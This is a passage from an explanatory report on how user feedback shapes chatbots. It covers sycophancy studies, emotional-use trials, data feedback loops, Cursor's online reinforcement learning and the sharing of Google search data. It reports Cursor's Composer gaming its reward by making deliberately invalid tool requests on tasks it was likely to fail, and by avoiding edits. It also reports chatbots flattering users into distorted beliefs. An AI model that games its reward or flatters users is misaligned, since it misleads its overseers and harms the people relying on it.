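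Anthropic also tested whether one of its preference models, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, had the same bias as users' ratings. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. So the preference model neither shared users' apparent preference for such answers nor corrected for it. The grader in this test was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect.

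### A month of daily use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports their randomised trial, in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were assigned to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

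Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people, depended on the chatbot more emotionally and used it more compulsively, even after accounting for their scores earlier in the study. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more, so the trial doesn't show that the extra time caused the loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness is just as hard to interpret.

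The study's randomised comparisons are less alarming. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than people using text, yet they were less lonely and less dependent once the analysis controlled for time spent. Controlling for time is a weakness, because the voice itself made people talk longer, and the adjustment removes any harm that came from the extra minutes. The advantage also faded among heavy users. Even so, the version people used most wasn't the one associated with the worst outcomes, which is a reason not to assume that every gain in engagement is harmful.

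The heaviest user in the trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. In a broader companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. As with Meta's safety violations, an average over all users could hide what happens to this group.

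Neither study compared a flattering chatbot with a frank one. The closest evidence is an exploratory finding from the trial that people who trusted ChatGPT more also became more emotionally dependent on it. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation raises trust, but the two findings together don't show that affirmation causes dependence, because people who were already becoming dependent may have trusted ChatGPT more as a result.

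Using a chatbot may also change what people want from one, as Carroll and colleagues' theory allows. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers caution that this preference may not last, because participants made the choice immediately afterwards. They designed a month-long experiment with OpenAI to test whether it does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes another trial, in which people had 20 daily sessions with a chatbot that either sought or avoided a relationship with them. Sharma and colleagues report that this trial found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

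### When frank answers do well

More flattery doesn't always mean more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an "objective" chatbot with an ordinary one and two that were deliberately sycophantic. The objective chatbot got the lowest satisfaction score (3.76), while the ordinary one got the highest (4.41) and was also the most trusted. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic in the researchers' other tests, so its developer may have found roughly how much agreement people like, and adding more may have gained nothing.

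Participants had an average of 3.57 exchanges with the objective chatbot and 3.28 with the most sycophantic one, so a company that tracked only the number of messages would have had no reason to think people disliked the objective one.

Franker answers did better when people had a problem to solve. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices used both a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. They rated the less sycophantic one higher for offering alternative ideas, helping them improve at the task and keeping them engaged. The study is small, but the result makes sense because flattery doesn't help people fix a broken program. One participant, however, rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable after it contradicted their mistaken theory about the task. That reaction fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions.

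Most of those 24 people couldn't tell the two chatbots' styles apart. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), by contrast, people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than others by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large gap for a psychology experiment. The results probably differ because the questionnaire asked about sycophancy. Users may be able to notice strong flattery but seldom have reason to think about it, and a thumbs button doesn't prompt them to. A developer could get different information by occasionally asking users whether an answer agreed too readily.

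Obvious flattery can also backfire. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination fake or manipulative. Cheng and colleagues found a milder effect, in which affirmation increased trust in the chatbot's integrity, but by less when its tone was warm and human-like. But if users give obvious flattery low ratings, training on those ratings will discourage it and leave subtler flattery in place.

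### Ratings after the outcome

People might correct their ratings if asked later. *RLHS* tried this with simulated consequences, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried it with real ones, using a browser extension called BITE. After a conversation about a decision, such as where to travel or what to buy, the extension prompts the user for a rating. When it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email, it prompts the user to say whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

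Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations and collected follow-up ratings for 71 of them. Trust changed between the first rating and the follow-up, mostly downward. Participants said they changed their minds after checking other sources or reconsidering their options, not just because time had passed.

This is promising as a method, but weak as evidence. The change in trust only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the form asked about six qualities. If there had been no real change in any of them, and the six were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would have been

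$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

The 71 ratings also came from only eight people, and asking someone whether they would change a rating may prompt them to change it. A larger trial could avoid the second problem by having each user rate only once, with a random half rating immediately and the other half a week later.

Delaying feedback probably helps most when users learn something in the meantime. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people continued to find the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, and felt more understood by it as the weeks passed. Most of the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs likewise continued to express those beliefs rather than regret. A traveller discovers within days whether a hotel was any good, but a man who decides, with a chatbot's encouragement, not to apologise to his brother never finds out how his brother would have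 responded. He may well give the same thumbs-up a month later.

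## Whether a large user base gives a lasting advantage

A thumbs-up can be valuable to the company that collects it even when it is a poor measure of the user's welfare. More users produce more conversations and reactions. If the company can use these to improve its chatbot, and the better chatbot attracts more users, its lead could keep growing until no rival can catch up. This supposed cycle is called the data feedback loop. The economists Hagiu and Wright write in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that many executives and investors assume such loops give an unbeatable advantage, and that they are wrong more often than not.

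### What the loop needs

User data can improve a company's model and so attract more users, but this loop works only if rivals can't get equally useful data some other way, such as by paying annotators. The gains from more data must also continue at the leader's scale, and what the company learns from one user must help others. The company must improve its model before rivals catch up by other means, and people must notice the improvement and switch because of it.

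How soon the gains level off matters a great deal. Suppose a chatbot's quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, depends on the number of conversations $N$ it has learned from:

$$Q(N) = 100 \cdot \frac{N}{N+k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of conversations needed to get halfway to the maximum. The table uses invented numbers for a leader with 100 million conversations and a rival with 10 million.

| Conversations needed to get halfway ($k$) | Leader's quality | Rival's quality |
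|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| 10 million | 90.9 | 50.0 |
| 1 billion | 9.1 | 1.0 |

The leader has ten times as much data in every row, but it is far ahead only in the middle row. In the first row both companies have learned nearly all there is to learn, and in the last row neither has learned much.

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model competition over time between firms that learn from customer data. In their model, a firm's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve, how that curve differs from its rival's, how much data each firm already has, and what customers expect. They distinguish across-user learning, in which a firm pools data from many customers, from within-user learning, in which it learns from one customer's repeated use.

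A chatbot's memory is a form of within-user learning, which can help a company keep its users but doesn't help it win new ones. The data feedback loop depends mainly on across-user learning, such as training a shared model on ratings.

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), which presents an earlier version of the model, Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning from customers from the learning economists usually study, in which a factory's costs fall with practice. Learning from customers makes a product more valuable to buyers, and the product can improve while they are still using it. Someone choosing a chatbot today may therefore care how many other people will use it next year. But Hagiu and Wright argue that this effect is usually weaker than an ordinary network effect. A messaging app is useless if none of your friends have it, but a good chatbot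 would be just as good today if you were its only user.

Other economists are more worried. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Prüfer (also a co-author of this paper) and Schottmüller in which user data makes innovation cheaper. If a small firm launches a better product, the leader can copy it at lower cost and regain its lead. Investors foresee this and don't fund the small firm, so the leader faces no threat and puts little effort into improving its product. The chatbot market hasn't reached that point, since several companies are still spending heavily to compete.

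### Evidence from search engines

Economists have measured the value of user data much more carefully for search engines than for chatbots. People click on some search results and ignore others, and the search engine can use those clicks to rank the results better next time.

Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only how much data from past searches the algorithm could use. Assessors then rated the results without knowing where they came from. More data substantially improved the results for rare queries but made almost no difference for popular ones.

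On popular queries, Cliqz did about as well as Google, since even a small search engine has data from many past searches for something like the weather in Berlin. On rare queries, Google's results were only slightly worse, while Cliqz's were much worse. A part number for an old dishwasher might have dozens of past clicks at Google and none at Cliqz. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in the study and accounted for the overall gap in quality.

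Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found smaller benefits for Microsoft's Bing, which has far more data than Cliqz had. They used Bing's logs to see how often people clicked on results for queries that were new to it, and how this changed as data accumulated. The relationship was logarithmic:

$$q(N) = a + b \ln N$$

One study estimates that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. The study calls this estimate more speculative than its other findings because it requires strong assumptions.

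On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the data adds the same amount. If access to Google's data multiplied Bing's data by ten (an assumed figure), the gain of 1.3 percentage points would come to about 0.4 points per doubling. The gap between two companies is $b \ln(N_1/N_2)$, which depends only on the ratio of their data, so it stays the same if both double their data. A leader can therefore keep an advantage for as long as it has more data, but the advantage doesn't grow if both companies grow at the same rate. A rival with a hundredth of the leader's data also learns about a hundred times as much from its next search.

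The two studies differ partly because they looked at companies of very different sizes and measured quality differently. Other evidence that Klein and colleagues review generally supports the idea that more data helps. When a Chinese search engine lost access to data from the market leader, clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

Better results may not attract many users, though. In an experiment with 2,354 Americans, Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks. For some of these people, they made Bing worse by reversing the order of its ordinary results. Bing's market share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points as a result. This drop could have been due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a loss of up to 9 points. In simulations, giving Bing Google's data barely changed either company's market share.

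Inattention and lack of experience mattered more. A third of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks then chose to keep it, often because it was better than they had expected. Other users agreed to let the researchers change their default to Bing for two days, and were left to switch back themselves. Two months later, 46% of them were still using Bing, and many said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. A popular product can stay popular without any data feedback loop because most people never try the alternatives. Three of the study's five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

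Chatbots depend less on clicks than search engines do. Pre-training on public text lets a chatbot answer many questions that none of its users has asked before, so a new company can start without a log of past users' questions. Aouad and colleagues' theory and Chai's experiments suggest that more feedback brings diminishing returns for chatbots too.

### What Chatbot Arena data can teach a model

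Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) has given researchers a rare chance to see how user data affects a language model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of its comparisons and found that the data went mostly to large companies. It estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%.

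Some of this inequality came from the site's rules. Companies that served their models through their own programming interfaces saw every prompt those models received, while others could request only a fifth of the data involving their models. Companies could also test several versions privately, as Meta did with 27 before releasing Llama 4, and each version brought in more prompts.

To estimate how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model (7 billion parameters), varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

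| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge didn't improve. Part of the reason is that Arena prompts repeat. Of the December 2024 prompts that Singh and colleagues received, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month. Arena also attracts a disproportionate share of developers, and its visitors ask a lot of puzzles. One released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A model can get better at these questions without getting better at summarising long contracts, which would exceed the site's 12,000-character limit.

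MMLU isn't an ideal check, however, because a short round of training on conversations would rarely teach a model many new facts. ArenaHard prompts are also real and difficult questions, so doing better on them has some value. If the Arena answers used in training came from stronger models, some of the gain came from imitating those models. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers about how rarely visitors saw its model.

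The same result looks more encouraging for a company that trains on its own users' data. A model trained on one audience's questions became better at that audience's questions. This is a problem for a leaderboard meant to measure general ability, but a company wants its model to get better at its own customers' questions.

Training also used modest amounts of data. It ran for about 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or roughly 166,000 examples. The first 50,000 or so Arena examples raised the win rate by 19 points, and the next 67,000 added only 7. Many companies much smaller than OpenAI could collect that many conversations.

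### Coding tools that retrain within hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published the clearest account of a fast feedback loop in a commercial language-model product. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a lot of data on which suggestions programmers accept and reject.

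Cursor wanted the model to stay silent when it was likely to be wrong. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Making a suggestion earns a positive reward on average only when programmers would accept it more than a quarter of the time. The model doesn't have to calculate the acceptance probability $p$ explicitly, because training makes suggestions more common in situations where their average reward has been positive and less common elsewhere.

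The method, known as policy gradient, estimates how to change the model's weights $\theta$ from

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the model's action and $R$ is its reward. The average has to cover actions by the current model. As soon as training changes the weights, the old data no longer matches, so Cursor has to release the new version and watch how people react. It takes the company 1.5 to 2 hours to do this and collect data for the next step, compared with weeks or months for a typical chatbot.

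The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that programmers didn't want. If they had previously accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. This helps programmers concentrate, but the model could have achieved it without becoming any better at writing code.

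Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for programmers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after running tests to catch regressions. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The post gives no margins of error.

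During training, Composer also learned to make invalid tool requests, such as badly formed commands to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded examples containing these requests, so they weren't penalized. Suppose success earned +1 and failure −1, and the model failed at a certain kind of task 80% of the time. Trying the task would earn −0.6 on average, while an invalid request would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

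In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Asking is often sensible, but Cursor found that without a correction the model would edit less and less. Staff noticed the decline in edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such shortcuts are less likely to succeed with live users, because people trying to finish their work will notice them. This argument is reasonable for broken edits but weaker for flattery, which GPT-4o's test users rewarded.

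Coding tools suit this approach unusually well. Programmers accept or reject suggestions constantly, whereas explicit ratings of chatbot answers are too rare for most small companies to collect in bulk. Programmers also have to keep working with the code, so whether they keep an edit is some evidence of its quality. Cursor says the signal is still noisy enough to need large batches of data, which favours a product with a lot of traffic. But it hasn't published how the gains vary with traffic, so its results don't show how much worse a company with a tenth of the users would do.

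### Advertising text at Meta

Meta has an even more direct source of feedback, because it knows how often people click on the advertisements it shows. It trained a language model to write variations of advertisers' text, using the past performance of ads as the reward. In a ten-week A/B test on Facebook with nearly 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 ad variations, click-through rates were 6.7% higher with this model than with one trained to imitate selected ads. A rate of 3%, for example, would rise to 3.2%. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.03).

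Rivals don't have Meta's records of which ads worked, so this is good evidence that exclusive data can improve a product. But it doesn't show how much data the method needs, and a smaller advertising company might get most of the same gain from its own records. A higher click-through rate also doesn't show that the text was honest or that customers liked what they bought.

### Strong models with smaller audiences

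The companies with the most users don't have clearly better models, which suggests that user data isn't decisive for general ability. Anthropic has a far smaller consumer audience than OpenAI, and until the autumn of 2025 it didn't train on consumers' chats by default, but its models have been at or near the top of capability rankings in 2026. Open-weight models have been only a few months behind the leaders, though their developers can't see most of the conversations people have with them.

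A company with a modest audience could start from a free model and come close to the best available, as Cursor did. It built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index when those models used their lower reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

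Although Cursor can retrain on users' reactions several times a day, it attributes the improvement over Composer 2 to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. Jackson and colleagues also say that coding models learn mainly in simulated environments. They consider live data useful because a simulation can copy the computer well but not the person giving instructions.

Simulated tasks work well in programming because software can check the answers. A model earns a reward when its program passes the tests, without a user having to rate it. The same is true of maths problems with known solutions. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) calls training on simulated tasks the dominant way to turn a language model into a capable coding agent. A company can generate as many of these tasks as it can afford, without waiting for customers to supply them.

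A company may still benefit from having a real product. *Train What You Deploy* points out that commercial coding agents do things that simplified training software leaves out, such as shortening a long history or recovering from a failed command. A model trained without these steps can struggle in the product. But training the model inside the real software solves much of this problem, and doing so depends more on having the software than on having users.

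This evidence doesn't prove that user data is useless for reasoning, since Anthropic, Moonshot and Cursor might have done better with a billion users. Revenue from a large user base can also improve a model by funding chips, researchers and annotators, even if the users supply no data. If a company with many users does take a lasting lead, that revenue may explain more of the lead than its chat logs do.

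### Where a large audience helps most

User data seems most useful for things that only users can judge, such as tone. Han and colleagues found that training on users' heart reactions made Meta AI more cheerful, and Meta could not have learned from an answer key how cheerful people wanted it to be. But an advantage in tone probably won't last long, because competitors can easily see how a popular chatbot talks and train their own models to sound similar.

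A model's fit to a particular product is harder to copy. Cursor's data shows when programmers want a suggestion in Cursor's editor, and Meta's shows which ads work on Facebook. Meta's AI characters improved more when it trained them on recent conversations than on older ones, and logs from a rival's product would probably be less useful still. The data does give a company an advantage, but that advantage may not extend far beyond the product that produced it.

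A large user base probably helps most with finding rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a particular combination of medicines once in every million conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would make the mistake 100 times a day, while one with 100,000 would make it about once every ten days. Someone still has to notice the mistake, but engineers are much more likely to spot a pattern in 100 cases than in one. Google has a similar advantage on rare searches, where a small search engine may have nothing to learn from.

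There is less evidence that mass feedback improves reasoning. OpenAI's heavy use of user signals in early versions of GPT-4o reportedly did little to improve it. Accurate corrections can teach a model to reason better, but paid specialists may write them more reliably than a much larger number of users who don't know the answer. The exception may be professional work whose results appear later, such as whether a repair held or a contract survived a dispute. A company that could collect these results might learn things that no benchmark contains.

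### Making Google share its search data

Courts and regulators have begun to treat user data as something a dominant company may have to share. Their orders so far concern Google's search data, but they affect chatbots because many chatbots search the web before answering.

In 2024 US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 his court ordered the company to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with rivals and potential rivals, as PC Gamer's *'People use Google because they want to, not because they’re forced to'* reports. The order extends to companies developing generative AI, according to Storyboard18's *Google seeks delay on sharing search data as it appeals antitrust ruling* (2026). In January 2026 Google asked to pause the data-sharing requirement during its appeal, arguing that it could never recover trade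 secrets once rivals had seen them.

The remedies took effect on 3 February, but by late May Google hadn't had to hand over any data. A technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and which companies qualified, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). In its appeal, Google asks the court to overturn the whole ruling and wants AI companies such as OpenAI kept from receiving the data. It says their products didn't exist in the period the case covered and that they are succeeding without its help.

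The government has also appealed, asking the court to reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides asked for priority, with oral arguments as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google filed its last brief on 19 October (Koenig, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*, 2026). It has also told the lower court that the government is demanding measures that go beyond the court's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

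The European Union has settled more of the details. On 27 January 2026 (InfoCom, *Η ΕΕ επιβάλλει στην Google αλλαγές για Android και Search*, 2026), the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places special duties on the largest online platforms. It adopted a binding decision on 16 July, and Google must start sharing data in January 2027 (Pala, *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data*, 2026).

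Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* reports that the decision requires Google to supply anonymised records of queries, clicks, views and result positions, but not its ranking algorithms. Chatbots that qualify as search engines under the Act can get the data if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and meet other requirements, including an independent security audit. They may use it to improve their search systems and to base their answers on search results, but not to train general AI models.

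How rare searches are treated could decide how useful the data is. If Klein and colleagues are right, rare queries are the ones that small competitors need most. They are also the most likely to identify someone, for example by combining a surname with a village and an illness. The decision removes some rare or lengthy queries to protect people's identities, but Google tried and failed to strip out more than 90% of unique queries, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). Recipients will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost.

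Google says the decision risks handing Europeans' private searches to unknown companies. According to Bluewin's *Brussels Puts Pressure on Alphabet*, the Commission answers that several layers of anonymisation will protect them. Google can also assess serious security and privacy risks before sharing data with a particular company.

Economists disagree about how much data sharing will help competition. Klein and colleagues consider it necessary for more competition in search but probably not sufficient. Simulations by Allcott and colleagues suggest that it would barely change the market, although they modelled Bing, which already had a large search log. A chatbot company with almost no search data is closer to Cliqz's position and could gain more. Hagiu and Wright warn that mandatory sharing can unintentionally leave customers worse off. For instance, a company that expects to hand over its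 data may have less reason to offer low prices or better service to attract the users who generate it.

The Commission's other decision of 16 July may help rival chatbots more. From July 2027, Android users in the EU will be able to start a competing assistant by voice and have it perform tasks inside other apps, as they can with Google's Gemini. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, many people kept using Bing after trying it, so making an alternative easier to try could help it more than giving its developer more data.

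Neither the American order nor the European one requires OpenAI or any other chatbot company to share conversations or ratings. Requiring this would raise a harder privacy problem than sharing searches, because long conversations are difficult to anonymise.
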